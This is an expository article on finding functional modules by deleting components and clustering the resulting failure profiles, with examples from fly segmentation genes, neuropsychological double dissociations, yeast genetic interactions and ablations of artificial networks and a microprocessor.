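# Identifying functional modules by ablation: grouping the parts of a system by how it fails without each one

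## Modules, deletion and patterns of failure

Identifying modules by deletion is a way to find out how a complicated system divides into working parts. A researcher removes or silences one part, records which of the system's abilities fail, restores the part (or takes a fresh copy of the system) and repeats the process with the next. The researcher then groups the parts whose removal causes the same failures and treats each group as a candidate functional unit. Geneticists use the method on genes, neuropsychologists on brain regions, and computer scientists on components of artificial neural networks. The main difficulty in all these fields is telling real units from groups that result only from how the researcher deleted parts, tested the system or sorted the results.

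### Three classes of fly mutants

A famous early case involves genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA and, in most cases, then translates into a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Some carry signals between cells. Others, called transcription factors, bind to DNA and turn other genes up or down. Many proteins work only when bound to others in a protein complex, so breaking the gene for any one member can disable the whole complex.

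Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus induced random mutations in flies, bred lines in which some embryos carried two broken copies of a gene, and examined those embryos. The skin of a fly larva has rows of hairs and small teeth that repeat in each segment, so a fault in the body plan is easy to see under a microscope. In *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980), they described 15 genes whose mutants had an abnormal segment pattern, and sorted them into three classes by the type of defect. "Gap" mutants lacked a run of neighbouring segments, "pair-rule" mutants lacked a piece at every second segment, and "segment-polarity" mutants lacked a piece of every segment. Although nobody yet knew what the genes' proteins did, Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus inferred from the failures alone that the embryo lays out its body on three scales: the whole egg, a unit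 two segments long, and the single segment.

A *component* is the smallest part that a study deletes; in the fly study, it is a gene. *Deletion* means removing or silencing a component. Geneticists call this a knockout, brain researchers a lesion, and people who work on artificial networks an ablation. A component's *failure profile* lists the loss on each test after the component is deleted. For the fly genes, the tests are in effect positions along the larva's body, and the profile records where the pattern breaks. A *cluster* is a set of components with similar profiles. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus sorted by eye; later researchers mostly use an algorithm. A *module* is a set of components that jointly carry out a function and are largely separable from the rest of the system. Sorting the profiles produces clusters, but calling a cluster a module is a further claim about the system that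 can be false.

For the fly it held up well. By the time of his Nobel lecture, Wieschaus (1995), in *From Molecular Patterns to Morphogenesis*, could report that laboratories had cloned 75 of the genes from the full Heidelberg collection, of which the segmentation genes are a part. More than half of the 75 encode transcription factors, and most of the others encode signals or the receptors for them. The places where segmentation genes are active in a normal embryo, which *Annotation of segmentation pathway genes in the Asian citrus psyllid, Diaphorina citri* lists along with their order of action, match the places where the mutants fail:

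| Class | What the mutant larva lacks | Where the genes are active | What they switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | One long run of segments | Broad, well-defined regions | Pair-rule genes |
| Pair-rule | A piece at every second segment | Every second segment | Segment-polarity genes |
| Segment-polarity | A piece of every segment | Every segment | |

According to *Modeling of Gap Gene Expression in Drosophila Kruppel Mutants*, control runs only down this cascade. The three classes, defined only by defects in larval skin, had turned out to be three tiers of a regulatory system. A later search for genes whose products the mother puts into the egg was about as successful. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, recall that about 30 such genes fell into just four groups, and that each group looked like a system responsible for the body regions its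 mutants lacked. Later work found that each of the four systems depends on a signal localised in one part of the egg and produces a gradient of a transcription factor.

Some genes were also misclassified. The 1980 classification put the gene *engrailed* among the pair-rule genes because its mutants lose large parts of the even-numbered segments. But the gene is active in a stripe in every segment, and *A review of the correlation of tergites, sternites, and leg pairs* treats it as a segment-polarity gene, as biologists now generally do. Biologists also long counted *Ten-m* as a pair-rule gene because mutants from independent screens all showed that defect. *Discovery of Teneurins* reports that in 2006 researchers found that adding a stretch of DNA covering the whole gene did not correct the defect. The defect came from mutant copies of a different gene, *odd-paired*, on the balancer chromosomes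 that breeders use to keep lethal mutations going in a stock. The mutants had therefore been grouped correctly by their defects, but the disrupted gene was not the one researchers meant to test.

The Heidelberg screen missed some genes despite its size. It covered about 27,000 fly lines with some 18,000 lethal mutations, of which 580, in 139 genes, visibly changed the outside of the embryo. *From candidate genes to omics*, a 2026 review, counts the work as an early unbiased inventory of a developmental programme, which is fair in that nobody picked the genes beforehand. But the researchers did choose the test, which was the pattern of the finished larva. Wieschaus recounts that drugs that block all new RNA make embryos go wrong an hour earlier than any of the Heidelberg mutants do, so some early-acting genes had to be missing from the collection. He and his colleagues went through the genome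 again, this time watching young embryos change shape, and found seven further regions or genes. The three that researchers had cloned by 1995 all encode proteins associated with the cell's internal skeleton, which are quite unlike the transcription factors and signals found with the first test.

### Between the single part and the whole

Modules in this sense are larger than one component and smaller than the whole system, like the four groups among 30 maternal genes. This middle scale matters even more in artificial networks, because the parts specified in the design are poor functional units.

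Such a network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that the network learned in training, adds up the products, and passes on a result called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer typically takes the previous layer's activations as input. The transformer, the usual design for language models, also has attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in a text to another. To ablate a neuron or a head, a researcher overwrites its activation, for instance with zero, and runs the network again.

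In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the mechanisms that networks learn, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are a network's natural units. Single neurons and single attention heads each respond to several kinds of feature. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Genes can also have several roles. Wieschaus notes that most segmentation genes work again later, in the nervous system and other tissues. A component can therefore belong to more than one module, and a method that puts every component into exactly one cluster will misdescribe it.

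### Wiring, activity and consequences

People who look for modules define them differently. Some mean parts with dense connections among themselves and few to the outside. Others mean parts whose activity rises and falls with the same inputs. Deletion finds parts whose loss has the same consequences. One might expect these three groupings to coincide in any well-organised system, and in the fly the last two nearly do, because the Heidelberg genes are mostly active just where the embryo needs them.

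Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, checked whether grouping neurons by their activity gives the same groups as grouping them by their effects in small artificial networks. They trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the 249 that did so reasonably well, and scored the similarity of each pair of neurons within each of the two 64-neuron hidden layers in eight ways. Four of the scores were "upstream" and compared how two neurons respond to the input, for example whether their activations vary together from image to image. The other four were "downstream" and compared how two neurons affect the output, for example whether nudging either one shifts the network's answer in a similar way. An algorithm then grouped the neurons separately for each score, rarely into more than six clusters per layer.

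The three had expected all eight groupings to be broadly consistent. The upstream scores produced similar groupings, and the downstream scores mostly did too, but there was little overlap between the two families. Neurons that respond to the same things often have different effects.

The networks were tiny, and Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may have no modular solution to find. Their downstream scores measure the effect of very small changes, which need not match the effect of removing a neuron. The disagreement also appeared in untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly, so part of it comes from the measures rather than from anything the networks learned. Still, the disagreement is enough to rule out treating a group found by activity as a group found by deletion. Wiring is no safer a substitute for deletion. Lange and colleagues cite earlier work in which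 even extremely sparse connections between sub-networks did not guarantee that the sub-networks did separate jobs.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, did more than anything else they tried to raise the score for how cleanly neurons divide into groups. The score rose because the neurons had become near-copies of one another, which the researchers say has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module.

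### Double dissociation

The idea of inferring structure from patterns of failure is old, and its classic form, the double dissociation, needs only two lesions and two tasks. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 was considering damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Such damage makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber thought that even if it left discrimination by touch intact, this would not show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, because the visual task might simply be the more fragile of the two. Karl Lashley had already found a similar difference between tasks in rats, and it was no reason to think they have a separate brain region for complex mazes. Destroying more than about 15 per cent of the cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze,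 but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half.

Teuber therefore also asked for the reverse case, a second lesion in a different place that harms touch and spares sight. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation. If one task were simply harder than the other, damage anywhere should impair the harder task first, and the reverse case should not occur.

Two patients with damaged memory show how a second case can count against a theory that fits the first. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. That fitted the accepted theory of the 1960s, in which everything entered long-term memory through the short-term store. On this account, HM lacked only the last step. Another patient, KF, who had a head injury on the left side, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned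 new material normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he said this was theoretically impossible, as it was on the theory he held. The balance of opinion then moved towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

Shallice later found that damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation, as Davies explains. Suppose one system serves both tasks. Performance on task 1 holds up under modest damage and collapses under severe damage, while performance on task 2 declines in step with the damage. With invented scores, a patient who has lost 30 per cent of the system might get 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and a patient who has lost 80 per cent might get 5 and 20. Each patient does better on a different task, but the second patient is worse than the first on both. Shallice therefore proposed comparing the patients with each other,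 and requiring the first to beat the second on task 1 and the second to beat the first on task 2. A single system of this kind cannot produce that result, because whichever patient has more of it left will do at least as well on every task.

Even the stricter version leaves other explanations open. Two components might both serve both tasks, with task 1 depending more on one and task 2 on the other, or there may be no discrete parts at all. Shallice gives the example of two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the opposite trouble. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the visual field is continuous. Computer simulations later produced more cases that complicate the inference to separate modules. Davies concludes that a double dissociation, like evidence elsewhere in science, can favour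 the theory with separate modules over its rivals without proving it.

Deletion studies with many components extend this two-by-two table to hundreds of rows and columns, and use it to group components as well as separate them. Grouping requires evidence that components belong together, which neuropsychologists have always trusted less than the evidence of separateness that a double dissociation provides, because an injury that abolishes two abilities may have damaged a single shared part or two parts that happen to lie side by side.

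### What the loss of a part shows

In 1874 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the brain damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. The psychologist Richard Gregory made the same point with a radio in an interview for Web of Stories. A radio may start to howl when a part is removed, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling.

Deleting one component and comparing the result with the whole system shows how much worse the remaining parts do on their own. According to Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, a lesion can establish that a region is necessary for a behaviour. Inferring what the region contributes requires a further assumption, which Davies finds throughout his field, that damage only subtracts and the undamaged parts carry on as before. Gregory's radio violates this assumption because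 its howl comes from the remaining parts interacting in a way they never did when the radio was intact.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the description of a component into what activates it and what effects it has once active, and would prefer to have both. Deletion gives evidence only about the effects, and that evidence is incomplete. The fly gene *wingless* encodes a signal that cells send to their neighbours, while *engrailed* encodes a transcription factor, which works inside the cell that makes it. In the early segments, the two genes are active in separate, adjacent stripes of cells, with an important boundary in the embryo's body plan between them. Biologists now put them in the same class, with good reason, since the embryo needs both to maintain that boundary. But Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus could not have determined from the misshapen larvae which gene encoded the signal.

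## From a table of failures to groups

Sorting by eye worked for 15 fly genes, but it is impractical with thousands of components and hundreds of tests. Researchers instead put the failure profiles in a table, with a row for each component and a column for each test, and compare the rows by calculation. Turning raw measurements into groups takes a series of choices, which can greatly change the result. Gheorghe and Hart (2022), in *Optimal construction of a functional interaction network*, built 56 networks of related human genes from the same raw knockout data and varied only the processing. Two of the best networks matched known pathways about equally well, and their processing differed only in the formula that converted raw counts into knockout effects. One had 17,000 links between genes and the other 15,000, but they shared only about 7,000.

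### Filling the table

Take an invented system with six components, A to F, and four tasks. Deleting each component in turn costs the system these amounts of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Deleted component | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

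A and B matter for tasks 1 and 2, and C and D for tasks 3 and 4. Deleting B does about half the harm of deleting A, and deleting D does about half the harm of deleting C. Every task depends on E. Deleting F changes nothing, perhaps because F does nothing, nobody tested what it does, or a duplicate component makes up for its loss. The two pairs, A with B and C with D, are easy to see, but it is harder to find a calculation that identifies them without adding other groups.

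The rows already involve a choice, because some components are hard to delete. According to *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) survives the deletion of any one of about 5,000 genes. About 1,000 others are essential, so geneticists use weakened versions of them, such as a gene whose protein fails when the cells get warm. The row then records a partial loss, and its numbers depend on how much the researcher weakened the gene.

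The columns limit the result more severely. *mSphere of Influence* repeats an adage geneticists have for this, "You get what you screen for." Suppose A also serves a fifth task that nobody ran, on which deleting A lowers the score by 25 points and deleting B has no effect. Including that task would lower the similarity of A and B from 0.999 to 0.73 on the cosine scale explained below. Without it, no algorithm can separate them, because the difference doesn't appear in their rows. Too few tests can also create false matches. On tasks 1 and 2 alone, C's losses of 1 and 2 points resemble A's losses of 20 and 18 (similarity 0.93) more than D's losses of 0 and 1 (0.89).

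Raw measurements usually need correcting before they go into the table. Yeast researchers often use colony size to estimate how well the cells grow, but size also depends on incubation time and experimental details. *Quantitative analysis of fitness and genetic interactions in yeast* (2010) identifies several such sources of systematic variation and removes them by calculation. If the tests have different units or very different spreads, a researcher may also rescale each column so that one test doesn't outweigh the rest just because its numbers are bigger.

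A less obvious problem is that near-duplicate tests weigh too heavily in comparisons. Gheorghe and Hart's table records how knocking out each of 17,834 genes affected the growth of 730 lines of human cancer cells, with each cell line serving as a test. The collection they drew on has more than ten times as many lung cancer lines as prostate cancer lines, so lung cells have far more influence on any comparison of two genes. *Whitening* corrects this by replacing the columns with mixtures of columns that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original tests, whitening multiplies the data by a matrix W chosen so that W Σ Wᵀ is the identity matrix.

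Whitening greatly improved the networks under all four of the scoring formulas that Gheorghe and Hart tried. It mattered far more than the choice between their two similarity measures, which become mathematically identical after whitening. But they judged the networks by agreement with known pathways, and skipped any pair containing a gene that the database did not assign to a pathway. The comparison therefore shows which processing best recovers known biology, but is weaker evidence about the new links that people build these networks to find.

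### Measuring similarity

Three measures are common. For two rows x and y with n entries each, the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them:

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two rows and takes no account of their overall size:

cos = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²)

It equals 1 when one row is a scaled copy of the other, and 0 when the two deletions harm entirely different tests. The top of the fraction is the dot product, which some researchers use by itself. The Pearson correlation, r, is the cosine after subtracting each row's own mean, x̄ or ȳ, from its entries:

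r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The measures disagree about the worked table:

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Correlation | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 13.53 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 364 |
| B and F | 13.49 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| C and D | 12.88 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 330 |
| A and C | 34.26 | 0.16 | −0.99 | 108 |
| A and E | 43.23 | 0.76 | undefined | 1,230 |
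| C and E | 43.83 | 0.76 | undefined | 1,170 |

By Euclidean distance, B is slightly closer to the silent F than to its partner, A. D and F are the closest pair in the table, at 12.85. Euclidean distance mostly reflects how much harm a deletion does, so it tends to group components whose deletion does little harm, regardless of what they do.

Cosine recovers both pairs and separates A from C. It is undefined for F, whose row is all zeros, because the formula divides by zero. Correlation also recovers the pairs, but its value of −0.99 for A and C is easy to misread as a sign that the two components are opposed. The value is negative because correlation subtracts each row's mean. A component with above-average losses on tasks 1 and 2 must then have below-average losses on tasks 3 and 4, and with only two kinds of task, the rows for A and C become almost exact mirror images.

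E is the hard case. Its cosine with A and with C is 0.76, which would count as a good match in many studies, although E has no special connection with either. Correlation removes what all of E's losses have in common, which leaves nothing to compare except, in practice, noise. If the measured losses for E were 31, 30, 30 and 29, its correlation would be 0.76 with A and −0.80 with C. If they were 29, 30, 30 and 31, both signs would flip, so measurement errors of one point would decide which group E is put in.

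Rows with small losses have the same problem. Suppose F's true losses are zero but the researcher measures a loss of one point on task 1. F's cosine with A is then 0.74, close to E's. Deshpande, VanderSluis and Myers (2013), in *Comparison of Profile Similarity Measures for Genetic Interaction Networks*, found this effect in data on two species of yeast. Cosine and correlation did well on the few most similar gene pairs, but their accuracy dropped sharply after that, because dividing by a row's length magnifies the entries of genes with very weak interactions. When they simulated batch effects by giving small groups of genes a shared measurement error, the normalised measures falsely matched weak genes from the same batch. The plain dot product performed most consistently overall.

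That recommendation does not work for the worked table, where the dot product ranks E as by far the closest match for A. The rows used by Deshpande and colleagues had positive and negative scores that averaged close to zero. Losses from single deletions are nearly all positive, so large ones inflate every product. Even measures with similar accuracy can pick out different pairs. Apart from correlation and cosine, which give nearly the same values when row means are near zero, no two of the measures used by Deshpande and colleagues shared more than 500 of their 1,000 most similar pairs.

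Components like E are common in real tables. *A simplified and easy‐to‐use HIP HOP assay* reports that, in a drug-screening collection of more than 6,000 yeast deletion strains, a large proportion are hypersensitive to compounds that work in unrelated ways. It identifies only 89 strains as diagnostic. Mitochondrial genes can dominate the results in human gene networks in a related way. The simplest precaution is to set rows like E's and F's aside before clustering and report them separately, E as a part that every task needs and F as a part whose deletion had no measurable effect.

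### Joining rows into clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with every component in its own group. The algorithm merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until everything is in one group. The result is a tree, and cutting it at some height gives the clusters. The method also requires a definition of the distance between two groups. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group, while single linkage uses only the distance between the nearest pair.

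With F excluded and one minus the cosine as the distance, average linkage first joins A to B and C to D, both at a distance of about 0.001. E then joins A and B at 0.250, slightly less than its distance of 0.251 from C and D. If A's loss on task 3 had been one point instead of two, E would have joined C and D. Single linkage is worse, because E links to A at 0.24 and then to C at 0.24, which puts all five components in one group almost immediately. Without E, the nearest members of the two pairs are A and C, which are 0.84 apart.

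Spectral clustering uses all the similarities at once. It treats the components as points, with stronger links between more similar ones, and looks for a division that cuts as little similarity as possible relative to what stays within the groups. Checking every division would take far too long, so the algorithm computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. An eigenvector used this way assigns a number to each component, and strongly linked components tend to get similar numbers, so splitting the components by sign gives a good first division. In the worked example, A and B get numbers of one sign, C and D get numbers of the other, and E gets a number close to zero.

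Neither algorithm settles how many clusters there should be. One popular answer is the modularity score Q, from network science:

Q = Σ (w − s²), summed over the clusters

Here w is the share of all the similarity in the table that lies between members of the cluster, and s is the share that involves its members, counting links to outsiders at one end only. If similarity were spread at random, the expected share inside the cluster would be s². Putting everything in one cluster gives a Q of 0. Lange and colleagues grouped their artificial neurons this way. Their algorithm split the neurons by eigenvector signs, kept only splits that raised Q, and then reassigned randomly chosen neurons one at a time to look for a higher Q. They warned that random links in a network may be the wrong baseline for neurons with similar functions.

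Maximising Q gives the wrong answer on the worked table. For A to D alone, the two obvious pairs score 0.30. When E is added, making it a cluster of its own scores 0.02 and putting it with A and B scores 0.10, so maximising Q returns two clusters, with E wrongly grouped with A and B.

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found another limitation when they clustered neurons by their wiring, using cosine distance and average linkage, and chose the number of clusters with a version of Q. This worked when the neurons formed several clusters, but failed when they all belonged together or each stood alone. For those cases they added a test against chance. If two neurons each have paths to 10 of the 50 neurons in later layers, they would share 10 × 10 / 50 = 2 targets on average by chance. They are considered separable if they share fewer than 2.

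A component that truly belongs to two modules needs different treatment from E. The human genes *KRAS* and *NRAS* drive different cancers, so cell lines that need one mostly do not need the other, and the profiles of the two genes correlate negatively. *RAF1* works downstream of both and correlates with each. Putting *RAF1* in a single cluster would break one of those links. Gheorghe and Hart use partial correlation, which measures how far x and y go together after removing what z can account for:

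r(xy without z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose, using invented values, that *RAF1* correlates at 0.30 with both *KRAS* and *NRAS*, which correlate at −0.20 with each other. Controlling for *KRAS* then raises the correlation between *RAF1* and *NRAS* to 0.39, and controlling for *NRAS* does the same for *RAF1* and *KRAS*. Gheorghe and Hart searched the whole table for trios in which both correlations rise like this. The results included other known cases of a protein with alternating partners.

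### Ruling out chance

Clustering produces clusters from any table, including a table of random numbers. Hierarchical merging continues until it has built a complete tree, even if the rows have nothing in common, and cutting the tree at three branches gives three groups. Maximising Q does little to prevent this, because just five components can be divided in 52 ways, and the highest of so many scores will usually be above zero even for noise.

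The basic check is to shuffle the losses within each row and cluster again. Shuffling preserves the total harm of each deletion but scrambles how that harm is spread across tasks. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces clusters as tight as the real ones. With few tests, this happens often. B's four losses have 24 possible orders, and four of them give a cosine with A above 0.99, so a nearly perfect match occurs by chance one time in six. Chance matches are much less likely in a table with hundreds of columns, provided the columns are not near-copies of each other.

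A shuffle can rule out an explanation only if it preserves the feature behind that explanation. Suppose task 1 is so fragile that every deletion harms it. All the real rows then resemble one another because of that column. A shuffle that moves values between columns removes this resemblance, so the researcher may mistake one fragile task for a group of related components. Shuffling within columns avoids this error, but it scatters E's large losses over the other rows. Lange and colleagues also ran their whole analysis on 500 untrained networks, which tests whether training produced the grouping. No shuffle will expose a fault in the measurements. If every attempt to delete A also damages B, the real table contains a false match that the shuffled tables lack, and the match will look highly significant.

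Resampling tests whether the groups depend on a few columns. Deshpande and colleagues drew a random half of the tests ten times and checked whether the same gene pairs came out on top each time. Dot product, cosine and correlation were the most stable measures. To compare whole groupings, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of components. Let N be the number of all possible pairs, p the number that share a cluster in one grouping, q the number that share a cluster in the other, and t the number that do so in both. Then

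ARI = (t − pq/N) / [(p + q)/2 − pq/N]

The term pq/N is the overlap expected by chance, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For example, the grouping {A, B, E} and {C, D} differs from the grouping {A, B} and {C, D, E} only in where it places E. The two treat 6 of the 10 pairs alike, but p and q are both 4 and t is 2, so the ARI is (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) = 0.17, close to the chance level. A low ARI on a small table may therefore come from one or two components that can't be placed, while the core groups stay intact.

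Held-out tests are a stricter check, because the clusters must predict losses on tasks that weren't used to form them. Suppose a researcher forms the clusters from tasks 1 and 3 only. B loses half as much as A on those tasks, so it should also lose half as much on the others, which means 9 points on task 2 and 0.5 on task 4. The measured losses are 9 and 0. A cluster that came from noise in tasks 1 and 3 would fail this test, but one that came from sloppy deletions could still pass, since the same collateral damage would affect the new tasks. Passing also proves little if the held-out task nearly duplicates an old one.

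### A second deletion as the test

Geneticists often fill the columns with second deletions instead of tasks. Let f be fitness, here meaning growth rate relative to the intact system, so that f is 1 for an intact cell and 0 for one that cannot grow. If deleting gene a leaves a fitness of f(a) and deleting gene b leaves f(b), and the two deletions act independently, the usual expectation for deleting both is the product. The interaction score is the departure from it:

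e = f(ab) − f(a)f(b)

Suppose f(a) is 0.8 and f(b) is 0.5, so the expected fitness is 0.40. If the double mutant's fitness is only 0.10, e is −0.30, which can happen when each gene makes up for the loss of the other. If its fitness is 0.50, e is +0.10. In that case, deleting a does no further harm once b is gone, perhaps because deleting b has already disabled a pathway that needs both.

Multiplying the single mutants' growth rates to get the expected value is also a choice. Under the "minimum" rule, the double mutant should grow as well as the sicker single mutant, at 0.50. Under the additive rule, the losses add up and the expected value is 0.30. A double mutant that grows at 0.40 therefore has no interaction under the product rule, a negative one under the minimum rule and a positive one under the additive rule. The rules agree whenever one of the two deletions is harmless by itself. Mani,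 St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, reported that 52 per cent of the 13,901 harmful yeast interactions then in a major database were supported only by studies using the minimum rule. In their comparison, the product rule was better at identifying genes that work together.

Mani and colleagues reasoned that two genes picked at random seldom share a specific function, so a good rule should score most pairs near zero. Their data were mixed, and in one set of very sick mutants the minimum rule came closest. A far larger set of more than 20 million yeast strains supports the product rule. In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025) looked at pairs in which the healthier single mutant had 72 per cent of normal fitness. The median error was −0.8 per cent for the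 product rule, −16.8 per cent for the minimum rule and 9.8 per cent for the additive rule, though individual pairs varied widely around the median. The argument also assumes that most pairs don't interact, which is reasonable for a cell with thousands of specialised genes but less clearly so for a small or densely connected system.

Some researchers express the departure as a ratio, f(ab) / f(a)f(b), as in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*. The choice matters most for sick mutants. If the expected fitness is 0.04 and the observed fitness is 0.02, the ratio is 0.5, a large departure, but e is only −0.02, which is probably too small to distinguish from noise.

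To build a profile for gene a, a researcher combines its deletion with many others and writes the scores in a row: e(a, b₁), e(a, b₂), e(a, b₃) and so on. Two genes count as similar if they interact in the same way with the same partners, even if they do not interact with each other. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants of yeast, computed the correlation between rows and linked the genes whose correlation exceeded 0.2. *SANTA* found that, in yeast data, genes with a known common function lie closer together in a network of similar rows than in a network of individual interactions.

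As a safeguard, Costanzo and colleagues also screened 40 of their mutants at least five times and compared the number of recurring interactions with the numbers in 1,000 random assignments that kept each mutant's total the same. They removed 319 strains whose rows correlated too well with others from the same batch. As in any such table, the result is still limited by the columns. *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* reports that the same genes can have different interaction profiles when the cells' surroundings change.

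Interaction scores also change how a part that everything depends on affects the grouping. Suppose deleting E cuts the fitness of every mutant to 0.6 times what it would have been with E intact, and the fitness of an otherwise normal cell to 0.6. Then f(Eb) equals f(E)f(b) for every b, so E's whole row is zero. The general harm no longer makes E resemble A and C, but E's row now has as little signal as F's, and comparing it with other rows can magnify its noise. If deleting E kills the cell, the row is again zero but contains no information, which is why geneticists test essential genes in weakened form.

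### Grouping the tests

Applying the same calculation to columns instead of rows groups tasks that are impaired by the same deletions. In the worked table, this pairs task 1 with task 2 and task 3 with task 4. The grouping is evidence that the tasks in each pair depend on the same parts, but it doesn't show how those parts divide the work.

Pharmacologists use this method to find out what a drug does. They expose yeast strains, each lacking one gene, to the drug and record which strains it harms. This record is the drug's profile. *Utilizing yeast chemogenomic profiles for the prediction of pharmacogenomic associations in humans* describes how researchers clustered the profiles of 12 inhibitory compounds together with the interaction profiles of genes. A drug's profile resembled that of the gene it targets, as expected if blocking a protein has much the same effect as deleting its gene.

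Components like E distort these groups as well. Across all six rows of the worked table, tasks 1 and 3 have a cosine of 0.74, which suggests that they rely on many of the same components. Without E's row, the cosine falls to 0.16.

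## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Shuffling and held-out tests can show that a cluster isn't noise, but not that it matches a real part of the system. Checking that requires a system whose parts are already known. Computer chips qualify because engineers designed them, and so do simulated cells and small artificial networks built with a particular structure. Deletion has recovered the known parts almost perfectly in some of these systems and missed them completely in others.

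### A microprocessor and three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as lost if the machine never drew its first frame.

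| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

The 186 transistors in the third row appear to form three modules, one for each game, but Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" grossly misleading. All three games are programs that run on the same circuits. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals for the other circuits. A single transistor might help to add two binary digits.

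Suppose *Pitfall* is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first frame. Breaking the subtraction circuit would stop only *Pitfall* among the three, but it would also stop any fourth game that subtracts. If *Pitfall* were also the only game to use some unrelated instruction, the transistors for subtraction and for that instruction would end up in one cluster.

The tests were also very coarse. Three pass-or-fail tests allow only eight different profiles, so no algorithm could have found more than eight clusters. For about 89 per cent of the transistors, removal stopped either every game or none, as with components E and F in the worked table. Jonas and Kording read the profiles directly instead of clustering them, but clustering would have added little.

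The study is therefore good evidence against inferring functions from a few complicated tasks, but weaker evidence against deletion itself. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled the code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They leave simpler custom programs for future work. They also used only one kind of damage, which was to leave a transistor stuck on. Such a transistor keeps passing current it should sometimes block, which is closer to the fault in Gregory's howling radio than to a missing part.

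The chip's activity was no better a guide to how it works. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five examples they showed had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns detected the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real features of the processor but explain little about how it computes.

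### One gate, three failure profiles

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, used a much smaller circuit, a flip-flop with seven logic gates that stores a single binary digit. It performs two tasks. In repetition, it copies each incoming digit to its output. In rehearsal, it keeps producing one digit and ignores later inputs. They cut each wire and damaged each gate in turn. Five of the lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone, and 16 abolished both.

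The circuit has two rough halves, one that admits or blocks the input and another that holds a digit in a loop, and both tasks use both halves. Researchers would usually infer from these ablations that the circuit has a module for repetition, a module for rehearsal, and a shared part that selects between them, but it has none of these. A researcher who trusted the double dissociation would reject the correct description, in which the two tasks share both halves.

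The pattern arises because a gate can fail in several ways. One of the gates resets the stored digit to 0 when the circuit is repeating and the input is 0:

- If its output is stuck at 0, the circuit can never return to 0 after the first 1, so repetition fails. Rehearsing a single digit from a fresh start still works.
- If it ignores the signal that selects the task, repetition works normally, but during rehearsal the next incoming 0 erases a stored 1.
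- If its output is stuck at 1, the stored digit is always 0 and both tasks fail.

The same component can therefore appear to belong to repetition, to rehearsal or to both. Chater and Ganis trace the problem to an assumption in the theory of double dissociation that damage only leaves a patient with less of some module. But a damaged gate can start to compute a different function, and a gate with two inputs has 16 possible functions. A study that deletes every component in the same way gets one profile per component, but the groups then depend partly on the deletion method the researcher chose.

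### Abstract and concrete words in one network

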